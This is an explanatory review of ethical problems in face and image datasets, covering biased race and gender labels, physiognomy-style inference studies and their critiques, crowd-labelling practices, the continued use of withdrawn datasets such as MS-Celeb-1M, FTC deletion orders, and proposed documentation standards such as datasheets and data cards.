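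RFW became a standard test of racial bias, and the team found that systems made about twice as many errors on its African faces as on its Caucasian ones. Random mistakes in the group labels would tend to narrow such a gap, so they probably did not cause it. But RFW leaves out most people whom Face++ could not classify confidently, so the result does not show how systems perform on them.

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether datasets agree about race. They chose four datasets, including RFW, that sort faces into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a separate network on each dataset's labels to learn how that dataset assigns race, then had all four networks classify the same faces.

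The networks were 81% to 93% accurate on new faces from their own dataset and averaged 72% to 81% on the other three. To measure how far the networks agreed with one another, Khan and Fu used Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of answers that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 80% of pairs agree when chance would give 25%, kappa is 0.73.

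Kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Khan and Fu then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups.

| Ethnic group | Region | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 0.94 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 0.89 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 0.58 |
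| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 0.49 |
| Filipino | South East Asia | 0.47 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 0.35 |

They conclude that each dataset's categories rest partly on stereotypes. On this view, the networks agreed so well on Black faces because the Black category was similarly narrow in all four datasets and fitted Gambians much better than Ethiopians. Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are large.

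The networks might also have disagreed because none of the datasets contained enough faces like these. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a network on each part. In three of the four datasets, the networks trained on these smaller parts agreed more than the networks trained on the four full datasets had. This suggests that the datasets follow different rules, although parts of one dataset also contain similar kinds of people and photographs, which could explain some of the agreement.

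A company that reduces its error rate for "Asian" faces on one benchmark may therefore see less improvement on another. Khan and Fu want a more flexible way to describe people, but they also cite an argument for keeping racial categories. People suffer discrimination because of the race others think they are. In a study of such discrimination, an observer's guess may be the right thing to record, even when the person in the photograph would disagree.

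### Gender from a photograph

Most face datasets with gender labels allow only two genders, and labellers usually choose between them by looking at the photograph. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that about 95% of the papers treated gender as binary. Buolamwini and Gebru also used two categories in *Gender Shades*, though they could check names and titles such as Mr and Ms as well as photographs.

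*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) compared the gender labels assigned by commercial products with people's own descriptions of themselves. It used 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had tagged themselves with terms such as "woman", "transman" or "nonbinary". The products were correct about 98% of the time for women who had not tagged themselves as transgender, but they labelled transgender men as women in up to 38% of cases. They mislabelled everyone who identified as neither a man nor a woman, because those were the only labels they could assign, and more training data would not fix that.

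A two-way label can still be useful for measuring error rates, since most people fall into one of the two groups and the gaps between the groups are large. But the results will not describe people whom the labels leave out or put in the wrong group.

### Skin-tone scales and self-declared labels

Some researchers avoid race by grading skin colour, which is at least visible. Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists designed it in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and they normally assign a type by asking patients how easily they burn or tan. Its six types distinguish lighter skin more finely than darker skin. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk released with Google in 2022, has ten shades and covers dark skin in more detail.

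Both scales require a person to judge. The individual typology angle, which IBM used in Diversity in Faces, replaces the judge with a calculation:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is the lightness of the skin in the image, from 0 to 100, and b measures how yellow it is. A higher angle means lighter skin. If L is 70 and b is 15, the angle is about 53 degrees, which counts as light skin. If the photograph is slightly darker, so that L is 60, the angle falls to about 34 degrees, and the same person counts as intermediate.

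*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared skin lightness in photographs with readings from an instrument held against the skin. Different photographs of the same person gave quite different values, and only tighter control of the camera and surroundings reduced the variation. Fitzpatrick types from the standard medical questionnaire also predicted measured skin tone poorly. An instrument avoids these errors but cannot be used on a photograph scraped from the web.

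Another option is to use people's own answers, as in the Brazilian benchmark UFPR-PEs. Its categories come from the country's census, in which 45.3% of people described themselves as parda and 43.5% as white in 2022. Diano and colleagues do not translate parda as "mixed-race" because the term refers to appearance and social perception, not ancestry. Two people with the same ancestors can therefore properly choose different categories. A dataset with the four usual groups has no category for parda, the largest group in Brazil.

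Self-declared labels do not depend on a labeller's guess, but people may have reasons to choose one answer over another. Diano and colleagues note that electoral quotas and public campaign funding may influence what politicians declare. The labels also do not show how a police officer or a camera operator would see the person.

The best measure depends on the purpose. Skin tone is better for testing whether a camera underexposes dark faces, and self-declared group is better for testing whether a public service works equally well for the communities it serves.

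### Labels that a face cannot justify

A hired labelling company answered 40 yes-or-no questions about each picture in CelebA. Some were about visible things, such as whether the person was wearing a hat. Raji and Fried object to other labels that are insulting ("chubby", "double chin") or that single out features associated with race ("big lips", "narrow eyes"). They also say that "attractive" can't be defined consistently. That label records what one company's workers thought of a celebrity's looks, but a model trained on it appears to measure a property of the face.

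CelebA remains popular even in fairness research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* surveyed 558 articles and found that 16 used CelebA, making it the seventh most used dataset.

Other researchers have tried to infer character or private life from faces. Raji and Fried link such work to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading a person's inner nature from outward features. The studies had reported high accuracy, however, so critics also had to explain what the models were detecting.

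In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they classed as criminals. Their best network separated the two groups with about 89.5% accuracy. The police supplied or published the criminals' photographs, while the others came from the web. Any difference in how the two sources chose or processed photographs could therefore have helped the network.

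In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed to another difference. In the few examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly and the criminals did not. If that was true of the full set, the network may have been detecting expressions. The critics could not test this, so the explanation is likely but unproven.

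Wu and Zhang replied that their work was purely academic and that critics had misrepresented their motives. They said they had cropped out clothing and controlled for obvious expressions, though not for faint ones. They also calculated that their system would be useless for screening the public. If 0.36% of people are criminals, and the system flags 77% of them and 6% of everyone else, then among 100,000 people it would flag about 277 criminals and 5,978 others. Only about 4% of those flagged would be criminals.

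This addresses the fear that the police would use the system, but not the objection to the label. Some of the 730 were wanted suspects, and the police had identified all of them, so at best the network learned to recognise the men whom the Chinese police pursue.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) studied sexual orientation using photographs from an American dating site. Given photographs of two people, one gay and one straight, their model picked out the gay person in 81% of pairs of men and 74% of pairs of women. Human judges were right in 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski said they published the work to warn people of a threat to privacy, since anyone could do the same with widely available tools. They also argued that the results fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

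The warning and the theory need separate tests, because a dating photograph shows much more than the shape of a face. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Given pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, the answers to seven yes-or-no questions about things like make-up, hair length and glasses were enough to identify the lesbian woman 70% of the time. The model scored 74% on a different group of people, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that grooming could account for most of its success.

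John Leuner's replication study (2019) trained a neural network on 20,910 new dating photographs, and it predicted sexual orientation with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. When Leuner blurred the pictures until little more than colour and brightness remained, a model still reached 63% and 72%. Most of the signal therefore survived the loss of facial detail, so the hormone theory is not needed to explain it. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from the face and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

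The privacy warning is better supported, because a dating photograph contains information about the person's sexual orientation, and a hostile government could misuse even an unreliable guess.

### ImageNet's person categories

The ImageNet competition had only three categories for people, but the full dataset has 2,832, out of 21,841 in total. They came from WordNet, which lexicographers compiled to record the language, so they included insults and slurs. In 2009 ImageNet's makers removed categories whose definitions were marked as offensive, but many other offensive ones remained.

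*Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay on image datasets by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, describes how ImageNet labelled a woman smiling in a bikini with a string of sexual insults, and a young man drinking beer with words for an alcoholic. Crawford and Paglen also made ImageNet Roulette, which applied ImageNet's person categories to photographs that the public uploaded. In his text about the project, also titled *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls it a provocation, meant to show that classifying people in this way is unscientific at best.

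The essay argues that offensive words are only part of the problem, because choosing any categories for people requires judging what pictures of them mean. Its examples come from the full dataset, so they are weaker evidence about the many systems trained only on the competition's 1,000 categories.

ImageNet's own team was already trying to fix its person categories. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive, or that could cause offence if misapplied, such as a religion or sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories. The flagged categories held 600,040 images, about half of all the images of people.

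The team then examined whether a picture could show each of the remaining 1,239 categories. Nobody can tell from a photograph that someone is a philanthropist, for example, so workers who label such pictures fall back on stereotypes. Only 158 categories passed, so about 94% of all the person categories failed one of the two tests, which supports much of what Crawford and Paglen had said.

The pair welcomed the removal of the images as a first step, but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Yang and colleagues concede that "safe" means only that a category's name is not offensive, and that it may still be wrong to apply the category to someone based on a photograph.

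The same difficulty arose later in the repair. To balance the remaining categories, the team had workers judge the gender, skin colour and age of the people pictured. The team decided that publishing these judgements about individuals would be unethical, and planned a tool that would let users rebalance a category without seeing the judgements.

Tiny Images, which MIT researchers created in 2006, also took its labels from WordNet and was checked even less. The researchers used 53,464 nouns and had software download about 80 million pictures from search engines, shrinking each to 32 by 32 pixels. In *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the categories included racist and sexist slurs, with pictures of people filed under them. The MIT team apologised and withdrew the dataset that summer. They did not attempt a repair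 like ImageNet's, because there were too many pictures to check and most were too small for a person to make out reliably.

### Who does the labelling?

Much of this work goes to people who accept small paid tasks online. Hara and colleagues (2018) followed 2,676 workers through 3.8 million tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace ImageNet used. Their median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US minimum wage of $7.25. The hourly figure includes time spent looking for tasks and on work that went unpaid.

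Dataset makers often do not know who their workers are. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Some said that the companies supplying workers would not reveal the workers' location, background or exact pay. Specialists were scarce even at much higher rates. One person offered $75 to $100 an hour and still struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and scans.

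Workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry. In the ImageNet audit, online workers spent about 5 seconds on each picture and experts spent 67. Wang and colleagues' study of wrong names in face datasets compared ways of asking volunteers to identify people. In the slowest, a volunteer found the right person in a picture and drew a box around the face, at 180 to 300 faces an hour. In the fastest, a volunteer answered yes or no to more than 1,000 faces an hour. Drawing boxes gave the most accurate labels, and volunteers who spent longer on a picture were more often right. The team used the box method to clean a new dataset, which took 50 people a month.

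Dataset builders usually settle disagreements between workers by majority vote. This works when one worker has made a mistake, such as misreading a digit or giving the wrong name. But workers can also disagree because a picture has two correct labels, or because it is too poor to judge. Of the 2,916 errors that workers confirmed in ImageNet, 597 were pictures to which both labels applied, and the workers reached no majority on another 598.

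Labellers can also disagree because there is no fact to report. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2023), two people independently applied CelebA's 40 labels to 1,000 of its pictures. They agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 labels. On "high cheekbones", "pointy nose" and "oval face", they agreed about as often as if they had each tossed a coin. A third person would have produced a majority for every picture, but would not have made those labels more meaningful.

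Finally, disagreement can reflect what the workers know. One person Zhao and colleagues interviewed got much better labels for building styles from local people than from outsiders. Another said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions, and some interviewees worried that reviewers would treat low agreement as a sign of poor data. A dataset maker who wants to publish therefore has a reason to report a single answer for each face, which leaves users unable to tell whether the workers were unanimous or split three to two.

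## What happens after a dataset is withdrawn?

When MIT withdrew Tiny Images in 2020, its makers asked other researchers to stop using it and to delete their copies. Most other owners have only closed the download page. That ends downloads from the owner, but it doesn't remove the copies on other people's computers, the datasets derived from them, or the models trained on them.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compares six cases in which the makers withdrew all or part of a dataset. Of the six, only the MIT team told people not to use the data. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M in April 2019, after Harvey publicised how it was made, and told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". It added that the employee who ran the site had left the company, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken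 down*. The MegaFace website gave a similar reason, that the contest had met its goals and the data was a burden to maintain.

The DukeMTMC website disappeared without explanation. One of the dataset's makers apologised in Duke's student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules by filming outdoors instead of indoors and releasing the footage without protections. A researcher looking for the dataset would probably not have seen the apology.

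People who read that a contest is over have no reason to delete their copies of its data. Less than two months after Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset was back online at Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers.

### How much did researchers keep using the data?

The most detailed count comes from Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. They studied LFW, whose makers never withdrew it, and the two most cited withdrawn datasets on their list, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. In December 2020 they collected the papers that cited each dataset or one of its better-known derivatives, finding 7,732 for LFW and about 1,400 for each of the others. They sampled 946 of these papers, and a team member read each one to see which data, if any, it had used.

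The table shows how often sampled papers published in 2020 used the two withdrawn datasets, and in what form.

| Form of the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Model already trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers on these two datasets, which implies roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. The true numbers are probably higher because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative and did not look at use outside published research. But some of these projects must have started before April 2019, and their teams may not have heard about the withdrawal. The count is good evidence that withdrawal did not quickly end use of the data, but it cannot show how many researchers knowingly ignored the withdrawal.

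One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 DukeMTMC uses. It contains cropped pictures of single pedestrians, which researchers use to test whether software can recognise the same person on another camera. It stayed online, although Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original video anywhere. Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked, also reported 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, at least 116 of them through derivatives. The centre called the removal "only a cosmetic response". That is a fair description of research practice, but the removal did help the students, because it made hours of footage of them much harder to get.

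People most often used MS-Celeb-1M through a pretrained model, a network that somebody else has trained on the photographs and published. Such a model can recognise faces without the photographs, so people can keep using it after the dataset is withdrawn.

Derivatives can also create problems that the original did not have. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including six families of pretrained models. They judged that 21 enabled a new and ethically questionable use. One, for example, adds masks to the faces in LFW to help software recognise people who have covered their faces. Seven added labels such as gender, race or attractiveness. The original makers have no systematic way to find out about such derivatives.

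### From MS-Celeb-1M to the papers of 2026

No similar count seems to exist for later years, but one dataset's later use can be traced. The researchers who developed the ArcFace training method cleaned MS-Celeb-1M to make MS1MV2, which has 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. In the 2020 sample, MS1MV2 accounted for eight of the 17 uses of derivative datasets, and published ArcFace models accounted for 13 of the 26 uses of pretrained models. Other researchers later used MS1MV2 to help build Glint360K, which has 17 million images. Google Dataset Search lists a copy of MS1MV2 on the data-sharing site Kaggle, updated in December 2024, whose description links to code for training a face recognition model on it.

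In *FunFace*, Babnik, Boutros and colleagues (2026) present a new training method and test it with MS1MV2, MS1MV3 and WebFace4M, which is part of the WebFace collection mentioned earlier. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that Microsoft's dataset "has been withdrawn" and say they used data derived from it "to enable fair comparison with prior work". They do not pass the images on, and they encourage others to use available alternatives where possible. They also promise to release their trained models, and if these include the ones trained on MS1MV2, researchers will be able to build on another product of the withdrawn dataset.

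*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same data to protect privacy. It compares twelve methods of face de-identification, which alter a face to stop software recognising the person while still letting it read things like expression or age. The researchers pooled WebFace42M, Glint360K, MS1MV2 and MegaFace, then filtered about 70 million images down to 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people. Only three of the methods hid the identity of most faces.

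Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in these datasets gave individual consent. They describe the people as mostly public figures, but MegaFace's photos came from ordinary Flickr accounts. They publish a list of file names instead of the pictures, so that users can get the images "directly from the original providers". Microsoft and the University of Washington no longer provide the images, so a newcomer would need unofficial copies of MS1MV2 and MegaFace. The team also offers to remove people on request, but the list identifies them only by code numbers, so someone would struggle to find out whether they are on it.

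### Research-only terms and commercial use

Microsoft's research-only terms also barred people from distributing MS-Celeb-1M or anything derived from it, so anyone who published a cleaned version without special permission was breaking them even before the withdrawal. The terms disappeared with the website, and Peng and colleagues could find them only in a web archive.

They also found 21 software repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three restricted the models to non-commercial use, nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. It is legally unclear whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it. In an online discussion they quote, one developer said that nearly everyone assumes the terms do not apply, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Most of the 14 discussions they found concerned ImageNet, and they call their evidence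 of commercial use tentative.

LFW had no licence. In 2019 its makers added a disclaimer that warned against using its scores to judge whether a product is fit for commercial use, but the disclaimer has no legal force. By then, most new results on the LFW leaderboard came from commercial systems. These systems produced 41 of the 49 results added after 2016, compared with only 3 of the 38 added before 2014.

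It is also unclear whether withdrawal cancels permission that a researcher already has. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, count any use after withdrawal as a licence violation, but Microsoft never told existing users that their permission had ended. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the datasets they examined had no licence.

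### Should researchers be allowed to carry on?

Babnik and colleagues use MS1MV2 for the usual reason, to compare their results with earlier work. Their results table lists eleven earlier methods trained on MS1MV2 and only two trained on WebFace4M. A team that drops MS1MV2 can compare its work with far fewer published results, and reviewers may then doubt that the new method is any better.

Accuracy is not the obstacle to replacing MS1MV2. On TinyFace, a test of very small and blurry faces, the FunFace model trained on MS1MV2 ranked the right person first 69.07% of the time. The one trained on WebFace4M, which has 1.6 million fewer images, did so 73.31% of the time.

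Sharing a training set also does not guarantee a fair comparison. When both were trained on WebFace4M, FunFace scored 1.29 percentage points higher on TinyFace than the published result for its closest rival, AdaFace. But Babnik and colleagues had trained FunFace with a wider range of artificial changes to the images, such as added noise and rotation. When they retrained AdaFace with the same changes, the gap shrank to 0.32 points. They had to retrain AdaFace to learn how much their own method contributed, and they could have done that with any dataset. Retraining eleven rivals would take too much computing for many small groups, but retraining the best one or two is often feasible and gives better evidence than copying old scores.

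Moving to WebFace4M would respect Microsoft's withdrawal but would not solve the consent problem, because its makers also collected the pictures from the web.

Another argument is that once a dataset is gone, nobody can check old results or study the harm it did. Dulhanty and Wong tested whether people in MS-Celeb-1M were easier to identify, which they could do only because a model trained on those people's pictures was still available. Crawford and Paglen, who criticised ImageNet's labels, worry about disappearing datasets for the same reason. This is a good reason to keep an archived copy that researchers can apply to examine, but it does not justify training new recognition systems on the data.

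One more paper using MS1MV2 probably does little extra harm to the people pictured, since the photographs have been circulating for years. But every new score on the dataset gives the next team another reason to use it, so comparison with earlier results will remain a justification unless journals and conferences stop accepting it.

### Notices, registers and conference rules

Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone withdrawing a dataset publish a report with the reasons, the timetable, a plan for limiting any damage the removal causes, a way to appeal, and rules for later access. They also propose asking future authors to confirm that they are not using the withdrawn data. A permanent identifier would link the dataset to the report, and a central register would list every withdrawal. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that the sites that host datasets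 keep such a page online after the data is gone. Because some owners have left the field or don't want to act, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups publish their own lists.

These proposals would help the student whom Peng and colleagues found on Reddit, asking strangers for a copy of DukeMTMC to finish a thesis. But a register helps only if the people who run it check what they enter. In December 2024 TIB, a German research library, gave MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset of Guo and colleagues, a new permanent identifier. TIB's entry credits the dataset to five other people, gives the number of people shown as 10 million instead of about 100,000, and does not mention the withdrawal.

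Scientific journals have issued retraction notices for decades, and their experience is a rough guide to what notices can achieve. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked up a random sample of 400 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free index of research. The index had 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. Even so, 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may have cited the paper to criticise it, and an attempt to sort the citations by purpose was unsuccessful. Still, clear marking in a central index has not ended citation of retracted papers, and it is unlikely to end the use of withdrawn datasets.

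Peng and colleagues therefore also want conferences to require authors to name their datasets, justify the choice and check for withdrawals. This would help researchers who do not know that a dataset has been withdrawn. Babnik and colleagues knew, disclosed it and gave a reason, so only a rule against such use would have changed what they did. To be effective, the rule would have to cover derivative datasets and pretrained models, which accounted for nearly all the uses in the 2020 sample. It would also need an exception for studies of the dataset itself.

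### Orders to delete models

A regulator can order a company to delete its models, which a conference cannot do. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, did this in 2021 in a case against Everalbum. The company ran a photo storage app called Ever and had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition for sale to businesses.

Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement* lists what Everalbum had to delete: the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the face templates of people who had not agreed to their use, and any face recognition model developed with users' photographs. Earlier settlements had usually been milder. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) notes that Google and YouTube had kept the algorithms they trained on data that the FTC said they had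 collected unlawfully from children. A company that can keep its model loses very little by deleting the photographs used to train it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*.

The FTC used the remedy again in its settlement with Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain whose staff confronted customers over false matches. The company had to delete its images of customers and any model or algorithm derived from them, as the law firm Mintz (2024) reports. In March 2026 the FTC settled a case against the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million user photographs to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai told the FTC in April that it had deleted the photographs and the models trained on them, according to The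 Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and neither company paid a fine.

Such deletions can come late. In the OkCupid case, Clarifai had held the photographs for 12 years. Everalbum also stayed in business after its deletion order. It had renamed itself Paravision, and Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption* described the algorithms it had to delete as "legacy" ones. Its 2025 algorithm was the one that matched the two photographs of John Lennon with high confidence. A deletion order removes a particular model, but the company keeps its staff, its customers and what it learned from building that model.

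MS-Celeb-1M would be much harder to deal with in this way. In each of these cases the FTC could identify a company that had taken pictures from its own customers or received them from a business partner. The people in MS-Celeb-1M had no such relationship with Microsoft, and the models trained on their faces now belong to research groups and companies in many countries, so an order against Microsoft would not apply to them.

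## What standards have been proposed for building datasets, and are they followed?

Researchers have proposed standards for planning, building and publishing datasets. These apply earlier than a regulator's order to delete a model, which comes after a company has collected and used the data. Some standards cover only what dataset makers should document, while others also cover what they should collect and whose permission they need. The standards are voluntary except for a few conference rules and the legal duties discussed earlier.

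### Datasheets

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In March 2018 a group of researchers proposed the same for datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) lists just over 50 questions for a dataset's makers to answer in writing. The questions are in seven groups that follow a dataset's life from first idea to maintenance. The table summarises the groups, with an example for each from the face datasets in earlier sections.

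| Stage | What the makers explain | A case where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, who they are and who paid | US intelligence and military money helped pay for the photographs of Colorado students |
| Composition | What it contains, how many items, known errors, which groups of people appear and how the makers identified them | Later descriptions of LFW gave the wrong number of people |
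| Collection | How they got the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in it knew, agreed and could withdraw | Flickr users struggled to find out whether their pictures were in IBM's Diversity in Faces |
| Cleaning and labelling | What they removed, changed or labelled, and whether they kept the original data | Racial Faces in the Wild left out people whom software could not classify consistently |
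| Uses | Past uses, and tasks for which nobody should use the dataset | LFW's makers first warned against judging commercial products by its scores in 2019, 12 years after its release |
| Distribution | How they share it, and under what licence or restrictions | MegaFace left out the credits that its photographs' licences required |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, how to reach them, and how they will announce that it is obsolete | Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M down without telling users to delete their copies |

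Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to read every question before collecting data, while they could still change their plans, so they opposed generating datasheets automatically. They worded the questions so that a simple yes or no would not be enough, and tested them with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they replaced questions about whether the makers had obeyed regulations with factual ones that let readers judge compliance for themselves.

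### Labels, cards and machine-readable files

A datasheet can run to several pages, and most readers want to know only whether a dataset suits their own project. The Dataset Nutrition Label, introduced in 2018, is modelled on food labels. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a redesign made after data scientists complained that one fixed label could not serve everybody. Readers now pick an intended use on a web page and see the known problems that affect it, with colours showing whether there is a known way to reduce each one. Another panel describes the dataset more fully, with many questions taken from datasheets. The label can warn only about uses its makers thought of, and they need access to the data, so companies' private datasets are hard to label.

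*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes work at Google with 12 teams to produce 22 structured summaries of datasets, using a template that covers 31 topics. Pushkarna and colleagues found that readers had trouble understanding documents written for transparency because the language was dense and technical. They also brought together 30 experts from 16 teams, who quickly named examples of bad documentation but could not name a good one. Readers wanted to know what the makers did not know, including whether a missing figure was secret or unknown. The cards are intended for readers with access to technical expertise, and Pushkarna and colleagues recommend different documents for the general public, so the expected reader is not someone whose face is in a dataset.

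Croissant, from the consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The maker supplies a text file with fields for the dataset's name, web address, licence, files and columns, which software can use to load the data automatically. Further "Responsible AI" fields cover topics such as known biases and unsuitable uses. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle fill in the basic fields but leave the Responsible AI ones to the makers. This partly addresses Gebru and colleagues' worry about automation, because the makers still have to think about who is missing from the dataset.

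Croissant has a field for the address of the dataset from which a new one was made. If the makers of MS1MV2 had been able to fill in such a field, a program could have traced their dataset to MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues had to find such links by reading papers. But the field works only if teams fill it in honestly and completely, and a team that knows its source has been withdrawn has a reason to leave it out.

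### Planning a dataset like an engineer or an archivist

Someone can write a datasheet for a dataset that should never have existed. Two proposals therefore concentrate on how people decide what to collect.

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, compare datasets to roads or computer networks, which people rely on without thinking about who built them. They want dataset makers to adopt the habits of software engineers and write five documents as they go:

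- A requirements specification states who needs the data, for what, and whether new data is the best solution at all.
- A design document explains how the team will meet those requirements, and why no existing dataset would do.
- An implementation diary records the decisions people make during collection and labelling, with their reasons.
- A testing report gives the evidence on whether anyone should use the result.
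- A maintenance plan covers how the team will find and fix errors, and who will do it.

Each document has a named owner, because in a large project it is easy for no one to be accountable. Testing includes an adversarial part, in which someone looks for ways the dataset could cause harm, such as through a privacy leak or malicious use. An adversarial tester of the Brainwash café images might have foreseen that a military university would want to use them.

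Hutchinson and colleagues also draw two conclusions that would have ruled out several face datasets. First, nobody can recall every copy of a published dataset, so its makers should tightly control access if people may later need to challenge its contents. Second, a team should not create a dataset if it lacks the resources to maintain it and cannot accept the risk of neglecting it.

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) draws on the practices of archivists, who have collected letters, photographs and records of people's lives for centuries and have argued at length about privacy and whose lives they leave out. At the Hoover archives at Stanford, committees write a mission statement and a policy on what to collect. Professional curators then judge whether each collection fits, and may later discard individual items for privacy reasons. A team that starts with a mission has to work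 out who belongs in the collection and then find them, whereas the MegaFace team needed a million faces and took what Flickr had.

Some archives also give the people they document control over the material. Mukurtu, a system built for Indigenous communities, lets members upload their own photographs, describe them in their own words, mark sensitive ones and decide who may see them. Jo and Gebru suggest that makers of AI datasets could give contributors similar choices. Small institutions could share the extra cost by forming consortia, as libraries do to buy journals.

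Jo and Gebru admit that library consortia have suffered from bureaucracy and unequal power, and that critics of community archives worry about quality when many people contribute. They are most persuasive on enforcement. Most archivists are full-time professionals, and those who break the code of ethics can face a panel and lose membership of the professional body. That threat helps archivists resist employers who want to cut corners. AI researchers need no such membership to publish a dataset, so expulsion would mean little to them unless employers or conferences began to care about it.

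### Recommendations for images of people

The most detailed advice on datasets of photographs comes from Sony AI, whose researchers later built the FHIBE benchmark. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) limit their recommendations to datasets that test systems for fairness and reliability. They think documentation is usually written too late, because makers can change the stated purpose to fit the data they already have. They recommend that makers write a purpose statement before collecting data, explaining why they need it, who should be in it and what uses they will allow.

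They report that of 28 image datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021, only eight were made with fairness in mind. Researchers using the others often have to hire people to guess the race or gender of those pictured, which brings in the errors and stereotypes described earlier.

Andrews and colleagues recommend getting explicit consent, in plain language, from everyone identifiable in the images. For a child, the makers need a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement, and a child's refusal is final. Participants must be able to withdraw easily, including offline. Larger projects could let people approve or refuse each new use online, or set up a board of participants to decide. They call the opt-out offered by FFHQ, a scraped face dataset, hollow because people who do not know they are in a dataset will not ask to leave it.

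Blurring bystanders' faces doesn't protect them enough, because software can recognise people from the rest of their bodies at rates better than chance. The team recommends removing bystanders' whole bodies, clothes and belongings. In places with strict biometric laws, such as Illinois, a person should mark the areas to remove, since using face-detection software to do it might itself be illegal.

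Andrews and colleagues want the people in a dataset to describe themselves. Participants should give their exact age, and should be able to choose as many identities as apply, write their own answer and withhold their pronouns. Dataset makers could record the regions of the world that participants' ancestors came from instead of their race. They should also record skin colour, hair, lighting, weather and camera settings, which can help separate the effects of a person's appearance from those of the photograph. They should document the labellers' age, pronouns and ancestry, pay them more than the local minimum wage, and stop discarding minority opinions as noise.

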